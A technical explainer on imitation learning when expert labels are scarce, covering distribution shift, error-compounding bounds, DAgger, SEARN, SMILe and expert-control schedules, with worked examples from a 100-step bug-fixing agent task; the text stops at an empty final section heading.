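# Imitation learning when the expert can label only a fixed number of episodes

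## Why a learner that copies an expert drifts off course

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a system acquires a skill by copying someone or something that already has it. It suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can describe in rules. The usual motive, according to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), is that a person who could not program a robot can often still show it what to do. Researchers have applied it to driving, helicopter aerobatics, Go and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks on a computer.

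The learner is the system being trained, and the expert is the person, program or model it copies. An expert that is a language model is usually called a teacher. For example, the learner might be a language-model agent that takes 100 steps to find and repair a bug in a software project. At each step it takes one action, such as opening a file, running a test or editing a line. The state is the information the agent has when it chooses an action, which for a language-model agent is the whole interaction so far, including its own earlier output. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, so here H = 100.

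An expert can teach a learner by labeling a state, which means naming the action it would take there, or by giving a demonstration, which is the record of an episode the expert performs entirely by itself. A demonstration contains 100 pairs of state and action, all at states that the expert's own choices led to.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which pools the expert's state-action pairs and trains the learner, like any classifier, to predict the expert's action from the state. The learner never acts during training.

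### An early case

In 1988, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used a small neural network to steer a converted Chevy van. The network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), turned a picture of the road into a steering direction. Its first version learned from 1,200 simulated images showing the road from many positions, and it could follow a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. The next step was to train on real images while a person drove, but Pomerleau noted in *ALVINN* that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

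*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau trained a network to steer a van by copying a human driver. The driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the network never receives an image taken from near the edge. When the network drives, it sometimes strays there and has no example to follow. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and to adjust the driver's steering direction to match. With these extra images, about five minutes of a person driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train the network to drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

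The remedy works because road geometry is simple enough to calculate what the camera would have shown half a metre to the left, and roughly how the driver would have responded. Nobody can calculate what a software project looks like after an agent has spent ten steps editing the wrong file, or what an expert would do next, so one has to ask the expert.

### Distribution shift

ALVINN's difficulty is an example of distribution shift, in which the states in the training data differ from the states the learner reaches when it acts. In the 100-step task, the shift builds up gradually. At first the agent does what the expert would have done, so it sees what the expert would have seen. At step 12 it opens the wrong file. The demonstrations contain few states like the one it now faces, so there is no reason to expect its error rate to stay as low as it was on familiar states. A second mistake is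 more likely than the first was, and it leads to an even less familiar state.

Ordinary supervised learning does not have this problem. A spam filter that misfiles one message still gets its next message from the same stream. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the difference with a video game in which a learner copies a person steering a kart. The learner predicts well on the states the expert visits, but the kart does not stay in those states, and it leaves the track about three or four times a lap. Bagnell reaches this explanation by ruling out others. A simple linear model predicts the person's steering well, so it is not too crude, and its error on held-out images is close to its error on the training images, so it is not overfitted. More demonstrations do not help either. Bagnell's account is informal, and no finite experiment could establish his claim that no amount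 of data would help, but the process of elimination is sound.

Language-model agents drift in two ways, because their actions change the environment and their own words become part of what they read next. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repair software bugs in episodes of up to 80 turns. They represented episodes as points in a numerical space and found that the gap between the learner's points and its teacher's widened as the episode went on. In one transcript, the learner spends its first 29 turns looking for the bug without finding it. A teacher trained to solve such problems would rarely produce 29 turns like these, so its demonstrations would offer little guidance for turn 30.

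### How much drift can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Let ε be the rate at which the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states in the expert's own episodes, and let a step cost at most 1. If mistakes did not compound, the learner would make about Hε of them in an episode. Ross and Bagnell proved a much weaker guarantee for behaviour cloning. With J for the expected total cost of an episode,

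J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner is in states the expert would visit, so the probability that an episode contains any mistake is at most Hε. After that mistake, the demonstrations guarantee nothing about the learner's behaviour, so the bound counts the whole episode as lost, a loss of at most H. Multiplying the two gives a bound of H²ε on the expected loss.

A better proof cannot remove the square from this kind of guarantee. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a problem with only three states is enough to reach the bound, although their newer analysis weakens the dependence on H for learners that train with a different loss. The bound can also be too large to be useful. At H = 100 and ε = 0.01 it comes to 100, which is every step of the episode. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020)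 therefore writes it as the smaller of H and H²ε.

A worked example gives a better feel for the size of the effect. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, retell one by Kääriäinen in the paper that introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method in which the expert labels states that the learner itself has reached. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it receives the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. In use it receives its own previous prediction, right or wrong. Over H items the expected number of mistakes is

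H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

With H = 100 and ε = 0.01 this comes to about 29, against 1 if the mistakes did not compound.

A simple process gives the same formula. Suppose that at each step the program switches, with probability ε, between being right and being wrong. Once wrong, it stays wrong until another slip corrects it, because it otherwise applies the correct operation to a wrong input. The chance of being wrong at step t is then (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. For ε = 0.01 that is 1% at the first step, 9% at the tenth, 32% at the fiftieth and 43% at the hundredth, and adding up all hundred steps gives the 29 mistakes. The program slips at the same 1% rate throughout, an average of once in the hundred steps, so most of the 29 mistakes are consequences of an earlier slip.

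The quadratic growth in mistakes is clearest when ε is small. At ε = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the mistakes.

All of this assumes that an action either matches the expert's or does not. Strictly speaking, a robot arm that applies a force of 3.01 where the expert applied 3.00 never matches, so the size of its error matters instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially in H in such settings.

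### Mistakes that the expert could undo

The H²ε bound assumes that the agent's first mistake ruins the rest of the episode, but most mistakes can be corrected. If the agent opens the wrong file and the expert then takes over, the expert can close it and open the right one, and the episode loses only a couple of steps. If, however, at step 5 of 100 the agent deletes the only copy of a file that the task depends on, the expert cannot finish the task either, and the remaining 95 steps are lost.

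The recovery cost, μ, is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. It is about 2 in a task where every mistake resembles the wrong file, and close to H in a task that allows the deletion. Foster and colleagues define it as the largest value, over all states, steps and actions a, of

Q(state, expert's action) − Q(state, a)

where Q is the expected reward over the rest of the episode if the expert makes every later choice. Since μ is a maximum, a single irreversible action sets it, however many harmless ones surround it. Ross and colleagues use a slightly gentler version, which counts only the states that the learner can actually reach.

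In episodes of H steps, a learner with error rate ε on its own states has, on average, a total loss at most μHε above the expert's, where μ is the most that one wrong choice can add if the expert finishes the episode. The proof compares an episode in which the learner acts for t steps before the expert takes over with one in which the learner acts for t + 1 steps. The two differ only in who chooses the action at step t + 1, and a wrong choice there adds at most μ. Adding up these differences over all H steps gives the gap between an episode in which the expert always acts and one in which the learner always acts. With μ = 2, H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 2.

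The μHε bound doesn't show that behaviour cloning works well in forgiving tasks, because its ε is a different error rate. In H²ε, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, which can be estimated from demonstrations, whereas in μHε it is the error rate on the learner's states, about which demonstrations may reveal very little. The expert could get out of the wrong file in two steps, but the learner has never seen anyone do so and may wander about in it until the episode ends. Obtaining the better bound requires a small ε on the states the learner reaches, and the direct way to achieve that is to collect labels on those states, which are called on-policy labels.

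How far ε can fall also depends on the learner. An expert is realizable if the learner's model class contains a policy that matches the expert's exactly. In that case, in the standard analysis that Foster and colleagues set out, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Even then, bringing H²ε down to 1 in the 100-step task is hard, because ε must fall to 0.0001, or one wrong action in 10,000 steps (100 demonstrations). If the expert is not realizable, ε stops falling at some floor, and H² multiplies the error that remains.

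Much of the theory assumes realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is among those the learner can represent. Bagnell considers this assumption generally far too strict. A human expert, such as an engineer who remembers a similar bug from last year, may act on information that is missing from the agent's state, and no policy that depends on that state alone will reproduce her choices.

### What an expert's time can buy

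Expert time is the scarce item in all of this, and there are several ways to spend it. The table takes the 100-step task.

| Purchase | What the expert does | Whose choices led to the states | Expert actions obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task | The expert's | 100 |
| Label on one state | Names the action it would take there | The learner's | 1 |
| Labels on a whole episode | Names an action at every step of a finished run | The learner's | 100 |
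| Takeover | Takes control partway and carries on | The learner's up to the switch, the expert's afterwards | One for each step after the switch |

The 29-turn search in Lauffer and colleagues' transcript ended when the teacher took over, found the bug, wrote a patch and tested it.

Demonstrations and single labels also differ in how much effort they take. Dietterich and his co-authors proposed asking about single states because complete demonstrations can demand substantial effort from the expert and are sometimes impractical. But a single label can take effort too, since a person who labels step 60 of an agent's episode may have to read the 59 steps before it. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) define a cost ratio, C, as the cost of one on-policy label divided by the cost of one state-action pair from a demonstration. They expect C to be at least 1 and leave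 its value to the application. If C is 2, a budget of 10,000 units covers 100 demonstrations of the 100-step task, 5,000 labels on single states, or 50 of the learner's episodes with every step labeled. The ratio does not fit takeovers well, as Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of correction may cost less than separate labels on each state in it, but they do not specify its cost.

The best method depends on whether the budget counts whole episodes or single states. Li and Zhang explain that when it counts episodes, no interactive method improves on behaviour cloning in general. They prove that one can when it counts states, provided that mistakes are easy to undo and C is not too large. The unit also affects how much of each episode the expert should label. If the budget counts episodes, labelling all 100 steps of an episode uses no more of it than labelling one, so there is little reason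 to leave any out. If it counts states, each extra label in that episode is one that the expert can no longer give on a different episode, where the learner may have gone wrong in some other way.

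## Running the basic loop: label the learner's own states, add them to the data, retrain

In each round of Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm, the learner acts, the expert labels every state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger requires an expert who can say what to do in any state, an ordinary supervised learning method, and a choice of the number of rounds N and the number of episodes per round m.

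1. The expert performs m episodes. Store each state with the expert's action.
2. Train a first policy on these pairs, as in behaviour cloning.
3. Run the current policy for m new episodes. The learner chooses every action, so its mistakes take effect.
4. The expert names the action it would have taken in each state the learner visited.
5. Add these new pairs of state and expert action to the data, and keep all the old ones. The learner's own actions do not become training targets.
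6. Train a new policy on all the data.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until N rounds are complete, then test all the policies on fresh episodes and return the best one.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent opens the wrong file at step 12 and starts editing it at step 13, so its state at step 14 includes a bad edit. After the episode ends, the expert labels step 12 with opening the right file and step 13 with closing the wrong one, and it labels the state at step 14 too. The next policy therefore trains on examples of recovering from opening the wrong file, which the demonstrations did not contain.

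In step 3 of the general algorithm, the expert also controls some time steps, chosen at random according to a schedule β. Textbook versions differ in smaller ways. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) returns the last policy instead of the best one and assumes that the expert always gives the same answer in the same state.

### Why the loop works

The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of learners that repeatedly commit to a choice, find out what it cost and choose again. In DAgger, a whole round counts as one example. Let π_i be the policy that acts in round i, and let ℓ_i(π) be the loss of any policy π on the states that π_i visited, measured against the expert's labels. The loss of π_i on its own states is then ℓ_i(π_i). The average regret, γ_N, measures how much worse the sequence of policies did than the best single policy chosen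 in hindsight:

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π)

Retraining on all the data selects the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far combined, a strategy known as follow-the-leader. It works badly if that policy changes a lot from round to round. The changes are small if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. After n rounds, the newest round makes up only 1/n of the data, so with such a loss it shifts the best policy by an amount of order 1/n.

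Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, write out the resulting bound for AggreVaTe, a generalisation of DAgger that trains on the eventual cost of each action. The average regret is at most

G²(ln N + 1) / (2αN)

where G limits how fast the loss can change with the policy's parameters and α measures the curvature. The part that depends on N falls from 0.33 after 10 rounds to 0.056 after 100.

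At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average. Its loss on its own states is therefore at most ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. If that loss is never smaller than the error rate, the μHε bound applies, and the extra cost per episode is at most μH(ε_N + γ_N). After about μH rounds, ignoring logarithms, μHγ_N is no larger than a constant, which leaves the main result of Ross and colleagues:

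J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + μHε_N + O(1)

The term O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with H.

The bound no longer grows with H², but it now depends heavily on ε_N. This term is small only if a single policy can match the expert on all the collected states, including the unusual ones that poor early policies reached. If the expert is realizable and labels consistently, ε_N is zero. Otherwise, its value is unknown in advance because it depends on which states the learner visits.

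Strong convexity is another demanding condition. Cheng and Boots prove it for some linear policies and note that AggreVaTe has also done well in problems where nobody could verify it. A neural network's training loss is generally not convex in its weights, so for most current learners the argument is a reason to expect the loop to help but doesn't guarantee it.

### Counting the labels

The expert labels every visited state, so a run requires N × m × H labels. Ten rounds of five episodes in the 100-step task require 5,000 labels.

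The figure of about H rounds says nothing about the number of labels, because that part of the analysis assumes infinitely many episodes in each round. With finitely many, the policy's measured loss may differ from its true loss by chance. For losses of at most 1, Ross and colleagues allow for this with an extra term,

√(2 ln(1/δ) / (mN))

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Keeping this term below 1/H, so that it adds at most about one mistake per episode, takes a total number of episodes of order H². At H = 100 that is 10,000 episodes, or a million labels. Including the constants and setting δ to 0.05 raises it to about 60,000 episodes and 6 million labels. Even one million labels, at ten seconds each, would take 2,800 hours. Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis might need only about H ln(H/δ) episodes, which comes to 760 here before any constants.

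These numbers suffice in the worst case, but a particular task may need far less, so none of them is a sensible budget. The bound is also uninformative for small budgets. With 20 episodes, the extra term is 0.55, which allows for mistakes at more than half of all steps however well the learner has done. The scaling with task length is more useful. If a task doubles in length, the H² analysis requires four times as many episodes, each twice as long, and so eight times as many labels.

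### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition, all with linear models. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, so any large error ends in a fall. The learner turned a 25 × 19 pixel image into a joystick position five times a second. Each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labels. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. Behaviour cloning gained nothing from extra laps of demonstrations, as Bagnell also noted. With SMILe, an earlier iterative method that chooses at random among the policies from all its rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

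A lap has about 1,000 steps, so the H² analysis would give around a million laps, whereas 15 were enough in practice. However, the test was easy in one respect, because the kart learned and raced on the same track.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The learner saw only a grid of nearby objects over the last four frames and some facts about Mario, and decided which of four buttons to press. The planner supplied 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds. DAgger's policy averaged a distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. Behaviour cloning levelled off much lower because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when Mario was pressed up against it.

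The handwriting task involved about 6,600 words, which the program read one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and training with the program's own guesses, as DAgger does, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small partly because a mistake on one letter changes only one part of the input for the next, while a mistake in the games can change the whole scene.

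These results are good evidence that labeling the learner's own states can fix mistakes that more demonstrations do not fix. They are weaker evidence about how well this works when a person can provide only a limited number of labels, because only the kart experiment used a human expert. The handwriting task needed no new labeling, since the dataset already contained the correct letter whatever the program guessed.

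### Retrain from scratch or continue

The starting point of training matters for neural networks, but hardly matters for a linear model with a convex loss, because training such a model ends in much the same place regardless. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) describes tests in which a network was trained fully on a random half of a dataset and then on the whole of it. This network did significantly worse on new data than one trained from scratch on the whole dataset, and the gap was larger when the first portion was smaller. Logistic regression, a linear method, suffered no significant harm. The size of the effect may not carry over to DAgger, because both portions in these tests came from the same source, whereas each DAgger round contains different kinds of state.

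With a large pre-trained model, it makes more sense to restart each round from the same pre-trained weights than from random ones, and then train on all the data collected so far. *π*0.6* (2025) does this, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method for humanoid robots in shops, on the grounds that restarting limits drift and stops errors from building up across rounds. Both combine human corrections with reinforcement learning, so neither tests DAgger directly.

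Retraining from scratch also isolates the effect of new data in experiments. *DISEIL* (2026) retrains the policy this way after each new demonstration, so that no gain comes from extra training left over from earlier rounds.

The main reason to continue from the previous policy is speed. *RoboPocket* (2026) describes a system in which people record corrections with a phone and see the policy's behaviour change within minutes, because a server keeps training it on the corrections and the original demonstrations. In principle this need not weaken the guarantee, since, as Osa and colleagues point out, any no-regret method will do, including gradient steps on each new batch. But *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which such local updates performed worse than full retraining.

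Restarting from a fixed model is the safer default when the expert's time is the scarce resource. A few dozen training runs on several thousand labels usually take few resources compared with collecting the labels. Continuing training makes more sense when the expert would otherwise have to wait for the next policy.

### Few large rounds or many small ones

For a fixed budget, the bounds are tighter with many small rounds than with a few large ones. The allowance for chance depends on the total number of episodes, mN, while the regret depends only on the number of rounds, N. With a budget of 40 episodes, 4 rounds of 10 give a regret factor, (ln N + 1)/N, of 0.60, and 40 rounds of one episode give 0.12, with the same allowance for chance. Small rounds help because most labels in a large round go to one policy's mistakes, many of which the first few labels might already have corrected. The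 smallest possible round is one in which the expert labels a single state.

Laskey and colleagues provide some evidence from simulated walking robots, with a trained policy as the expert. They compared DAgger, which retrained after every episode, with DAgger-B, which retrained only occasionally. In three of the four tasks, DAgger-B updated its policy at episodes 2 and 8 out of 20, so the last 12 episodes came from an outdated policy. It did worse than DAgger in one of these tasks, Walker. It also did worse in Humanoid, the task with the most complex robot, where it retrained every 25 episodes out of 200. The Humanoid comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining frequency, because DAgger-B began with 50 expert demonstrations and DAgger with only one.

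Frequent retraining adds computing time. On the Humanoid task, DAgger took about three times as long to compute as DART, a method that adds noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations and retrains less often. Human experts may also prefer to label in long sessions rather than wait for a new policy after every episode.

Recent projects differ widely in the number and size of their rounds. *DISEIL* uses 20 rounds of one demonstration each, while *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses 5 rounds of 512 tasks for language-model agents. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) reports a single round of 800 episodes, used to fine-tune a behaviour-cloned policy. The expert is a model in the agent experiments and an automatic controller in the plasma work, so neither project had to schedule rounds around a person's availability.

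A reasonable compromise is to start with small rounds and make them larger over time. Early on, a few new episodes can change the policy a lot. Once the data contain 50 episodes, two more will barely change it, so retraining after every two achieves little.

### Which policy to keep

The guarantee is that at least one policy in the sequence is good, not necessarily the last one. Ross and colleagues note that it also holds for picking one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode, since the expected loss is then the average of their losses. In practice, people often keep the last policy because it was trained on the most data.

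Cheng and Boots built a small example in which this choice fails badly. An episode has two steps, and the policy is a single number x, the action it takes at both. The first state is 0, and the second is 10 times the first action. The expert always chooses an action equal to the state, and the loss is the squared difference between the second state and the second action. This equals 81x², so x = 0 is perfect. Retraining sets x to the average of the second states seen so far. Starting from x = 1, the second state is 10, so the next policy is x = 10. That policy reaches state 100, so the next is the average of 10 and 100, which is 55. The one after that is 220, and the loss grows each time.

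The procedure fails to converge because a small change in the policy causes a much larger change in the states it reaches. When the multiplier is below 1 instead of 10, the same procedure converges to the perfect policy. In general, convergence depends on a stability constant, λ, which equals the sensitivity of the training problem to changes in the policy, divided by the curvature of the loss. Cheng and Boots prove that the policies converge if λ is below 1, and they propose regularisation, a penalty that restrains the policy, for problems where λ is 1 or more. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) shows that, when λ is below 1, the average gap between each policy and the best one for its own states also shrinks to zero. λ is hard to calculate for a real task, but practitioners can save the policy from every round and check whether performance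 is still fluctuating.

Choosing among saved policies also takes data. Cheng and Boots put the resulting error at order 1/m, and further rounds do not reduce it. This is the drawback of very small rounds, because a single episode is weak evidence of how good a policy is. If the task has an automatic check, such as a test suite for the repaired software, every saved policy can attempt the same held-out tasks without using any labels. Even then, with 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 3-point lead is little reason to prefer one policy. Without such a check, the expert has to judge the episodes, which uses part of the labelling budget. Keeping the last policy is then a fair default, provided that recent rounds have been stable.

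### Signs that the loop is failing

In each round, one can estimate the policy's error rate on its own states without extra labels by comparing the new labels with the learner's actions before adding them to the data. If the expert disagrees at 60 of 500 states, the error rate is about 12%. The estimate is less precise than one from 500 independent states, because states from the same episode resemble one another, but it measures the quantity that the guarantee is about.

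Early episodes can be nearly useless because a weak first policy may get stuck and produce dozens of almost identical states, each of which uses up a label. Ross and colleagues suspected this happened in Super Mario Bros., where letting the expert take some of the early steps raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. In Humanoid, the policies that Laskey and colleagues ran to collect DAgger's data earned over 80% less reward than the expert.

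One remedy is to start with more demonstrations. The experiments in *DISEIL* used the starting set that gave a success rate closest to 50%. Finding it took a larger pool of demonstrations, and the starting set did not count towards the budget. Another remedy is to cut episodes short. The plasma work excludes data from after the electric energy passes a set threshold late in a run, so that training concentrates on states from which recovery is still possible. An expert who labels an agent's episode can likewise stop once the agent can no longer complete the task.

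When the policy stops improving between rounds, its error on old data can help identify the cause. If it fits the old data well but disagrees with the expert on many new states, it is probably still reaching unfamiliar situations, and further rounds may help. If disagreement is falling but the success rate is not rising, the remaining mistakes may be the few that ruin an episode, such as deleting a file. Averaging disagreement over all steps gives such a mistake no more weight than a harmless one.

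If the error on the collected data stays high or rises over the rounds, ε_N is large and no single policy available to the learner fits the labels. In Cheng and Boots' example, one fixed number cannot match second-step labels of 10, 100 and 550. The model may be too small, or the expert may answer differently each time in similar states. The expert may also use information that the learner cannot see, as the Super Mario planner did. More labels of the same kind will not fix these problems. The learner needs a larger model or more information in its state, or the expert needs clearer rules for choosing between equally good actions.

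## Sharing control between expert and learner while collecting data

A weak first policy can use up the expert's labels on states that a slightly better policy would never reach. Hanczor (2018), in a master's thesis on simulated robots, identified this early waste and updated the policy more often to reduce it. Another option is to let the expert take some of the steps during the episode. If the agent opens the wrong file at step 5 and the expert closes it at step 6, the rest of the episode reaches states that are more useful to label.

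A mixture policy chooses at random which of several policies acts. Mixing the expert and learner during data collection determines which states the expert labels, and this mixing stops when training ends. DAgger mixes only during data collection. Two older methods, SEARN and SMILe, also return a mixture of learned policies as the final policy, so the random choice continues when that policy runs.

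### One draw per step or one per episode

Suppose each draw gives the expert control with probability 5% in the 100-step task. With one draw per episode, the expert performs one episode in twenty on average, and the learner performs the others alone. With one draw per step, the expert acts just as often, taking five steps per episode on average, but the learner performs only 0.6% of episodes alone.

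Ross and colleagues bound the effect of choosing at random, at each step, whether the expert or the learner acts. If the expert acts with probability β in episodes of H steps, the distribution of states in the mixed episodes differs from the learner's own by at most 2Hβ, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. This bound is informative only when β is below 1/H. With β = 0.05 and H = 100, it is 10, above the maximum of 2, so it guarantees nothing. Choosing once per episode instead gives a bound of 2β by the same reasoning, which is 0.1 for β = 0.05 at any episode length.

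Randomly choosing who acts at each step also interrupts long mistakes. At β = 0.5, the chance that the learner makes ten given choices in a row is about one in a thousand. An agent that tends to search fruitlessly for 29 turns, like the one in Lauffer and colleagues' transcript, would almost never search that long. This saves labels if the habit is about to disappear anyway, but if the finished learner still has it, the expert will have labeled very few of the states where the learner needs help.

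Whether a policy is picked once per episode or at every step also matters for a finished mixture. If the mixture randomly picks one policy for the whole episode, its loss is the average of its members' losses, but this doesn't generally hold if it picks again at every step. For example, one policy might fix a bug by changing how a function is called, and another by changing the function itself. Either repair works alone, but an agent that switches between them may leave both unfinished.

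### Training one step at a time

Forward training avoids mixtures by learning a separate policy for each step of the task. Ross and Bagnell introduced it in their 2010 paper, along with SMILe. In round 1, the expert labels the first state of each episode, and the learner trains a policy for step 1. In each later round t, the policies for steps 1 to t − 1 act, the expert labels the state at step t, and the learner trains a policy for that step.

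The earlier policies stay fixed, so each new policy trains on exactly the kind of state it will face in use. The extra cost is therefore at most μHε, with no regret term, where ε is the average error rate of the H policies.

The method takes H rounds, and each episode yields one useful label. Giving each of the 100 policies 50 training examples therefore takes 5,000 labels from 5,000 episodes, whereas DAgger gets 5,000 labels from 50 episodes. If the expert has to read everything before each labeled state, they must read about 250,000 steps in total. The policies also share nothing, so what the agent learns about closing a wrong file at step 13 does not help it at step 40.

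Forward training can't be stopped early. In the pseudocode in *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018), the expert initially acts at every step, and each round replaces it with a learned policy at one step. After 40 rounds on a 100-step task, the expert would still have to perform the last 60 steps. Forward training is therefore useful mainly as a proof that the better bound is attainable, or for very short tasks with a fixed number of steps.

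### Handing over control gradually

SEARN, short for "search and learn", starts with the expert in full control and gradually hands control to the learner. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) designed it in *Search-based Structured Prediction* for problems such as assigning a part of speech to each word in a sentence. The training data contain the correct answers, so the expert is a program that looks them up.

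In each round, the current mixture runs through the training examples. At every state it reaches, SEARN tries each available action, lets the mixture finish the sequence, and records how much worse the result is than with the best action. It trains a new classifier on these costs and combines it with the old mixture:

new mixture = β × new classifier + (1 − β) × old mixture

Here β is the share given to the new classifier, not to the expert. At every step, SEARN randomly picks again which member acts. When training ends, it removes the expert and scales up the other members' shares so they sum to 1.

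Trying every action takes a lot of work when the expert is a person. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, one episode requires 1,000 completions averaging about 50 steps, and in the early rounds the expert would have to perform most of those 50,000 steps. A lookup program can do this with almost no computation. Daumé and colleagues also allow the expert alone to finish each sequence, a shortcut they report does about as well on easy problems.

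The proof requires a slow handover. If the new classifier acts only once in an episode, its measured loss describes its effect correctly, because the old mixture makes every other choice. If it acts twice, the second choice may come in a state that the measurement did not cover. The chance that it acts two or more times is at most H²β²/2, where β is its share of the choices, and the proof assumes the worst possible loss in all those episodes. Daumé and colleagues therefore set β to 1/H³ and the number of rounds to 2H³ ln H. At H = 100, β is one in a million and the number of rounds is about 9.2 million.

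They call these values pessimistic because the proof assumes that the new classifier always disagrees with the old mixture. In practice, they choose β in each round by testing on held-out data and use the same data to decide when to stop.

### SMILe in a 100-step task

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) keeps the gradual handover but replaces the costs of all actions with ordinary labels. It starts with π_0, the expert. In round n, the mixture π_(n−1) acts, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the learner trains a new policy π̂_n on that round's labels. The update is

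π_n = π_(n−1) + α(1 − α)^(n−1)(π̂_n − π_0)

In round n, SMILe transfers a share α(1 − α)^(n−1) of the control from the expert to the new policy, which leaves the expert with a share of (1 − α)^n. When SMILe stops, it removes the expert and rescales the other shares, as SEARN does.

The theory sets α near 1/H² and the number of rounds near H² log H. At H = 100, that means an α of 0.0001 and about 46,000 rounds, up to constants. After those rounds, the expert controls 1% of steps, or about one step per episode, so removing it changes little. Even with one episode per round, the expert will have provided 4.6 million labels by then.

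Ross and colleagues did not run SMILe this way in their video-game experiments. They used α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, which leaves the expert with a 0.9^20, or 12%, chance of choosing each action. Bringing that below 1% would take 44 rounds. In the 100-step task, the expert would choose 13.5% of the actions during the twentieth round, and the learner would complete fewer than one episode in a million without its help. The rescaled mixture would therefore first act without the expert after training had ended.

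The mixture also gives the earliest learned policies the most control. After 20 rounds and rescaling, the first policy has 11.4% of the control and the twentieth has 1.5%. The first policy trained only on states from the expert's own episodes, so it is the behaviour-cloned policy that the later rounds were meant to improve on. It would choose about 11 of the 100 actions in a typical episode. Ross and colleagues attribute part of SMILe's poor result in Super Tux Kart to this kind of random choice among policies.

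Ignoring logarithms, DAgger needs μH rounds, or 200 in a 100-step task with μ = 2. The comparison with 46,000 is rough because neither figure includes its constants, but DAgger's number of rounds grows with H rather than H². Ross and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger assumes more about the learner than the older methods, which require only a classifier.

When the budget is small, whether an algorithm reuses old labels also matters. SMILe keeps its old policies, while DAgger keeps the old data. Attia and Dayan point out the same difference between SEARN and DAgger. If the expert provides 250 labels in each of 20 rounds, each policy in SMILe's mixture trains on only 250 labels, while DAgger's last policy trains on all 5,000.

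### DAgger's schedule for expert control

In round i of the general DAgger algorithm, the acting policy is

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

where π* is the expert, π̂_i is the learner's current policy and β_i is the expert's share. The expert labels every state, whoever acted there, so the schedule has no effect on the number of labels. A common choice is β_i = p^(i−1), which starts at 1 and shrinks by the factor p each round. The simplest schedule gives the expert full control in the first round and none afterwards.

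The guarantee holds for any schedule whose average β falls to zero over the rounds, but expert control adds a term to the bound because the states in mixed episodes differ from those the learner reaches alone. With H = 100, losses of at most 1 and 100 rounds, this term is 0.02 for the first-round schedule, 0.17 for p = 0.5 and 1.07 for p = 0.9, by the formula of Ross and colleagues. For p = 0.9, the term exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is still uninformative after 100 rounds.

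Ross and colleagues remark that the first-round schedule often performs best in practice, but they published little evidence for this. They compared schedules only in the Super Mario experiment, where p = 0.5 did better than the first-round schedule by less than 2%. Some of that lead may be luck, since p = 0.5 was the best of nine values they tried. With p = 0.9, learning was much slower and the policy was still improving after 20 rounds. On average, the expert controls 5% of all steps over 20 rounds with the first-round schedule, 10% with p = 0.5 and 44% with p = 0.9. The results suggest that a little extra expert control makes hardly any difference and that a lot of it slows learning.

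Testing nine schedules was practical because a planner supplied the 100,000 labels for each run. Someone with a fixed number of human labels gets only one run. The first-round schedule is a sensible default for it because it has nothing to tune and performed within 2% of the best alternative.

### Letting the expert finish the episode

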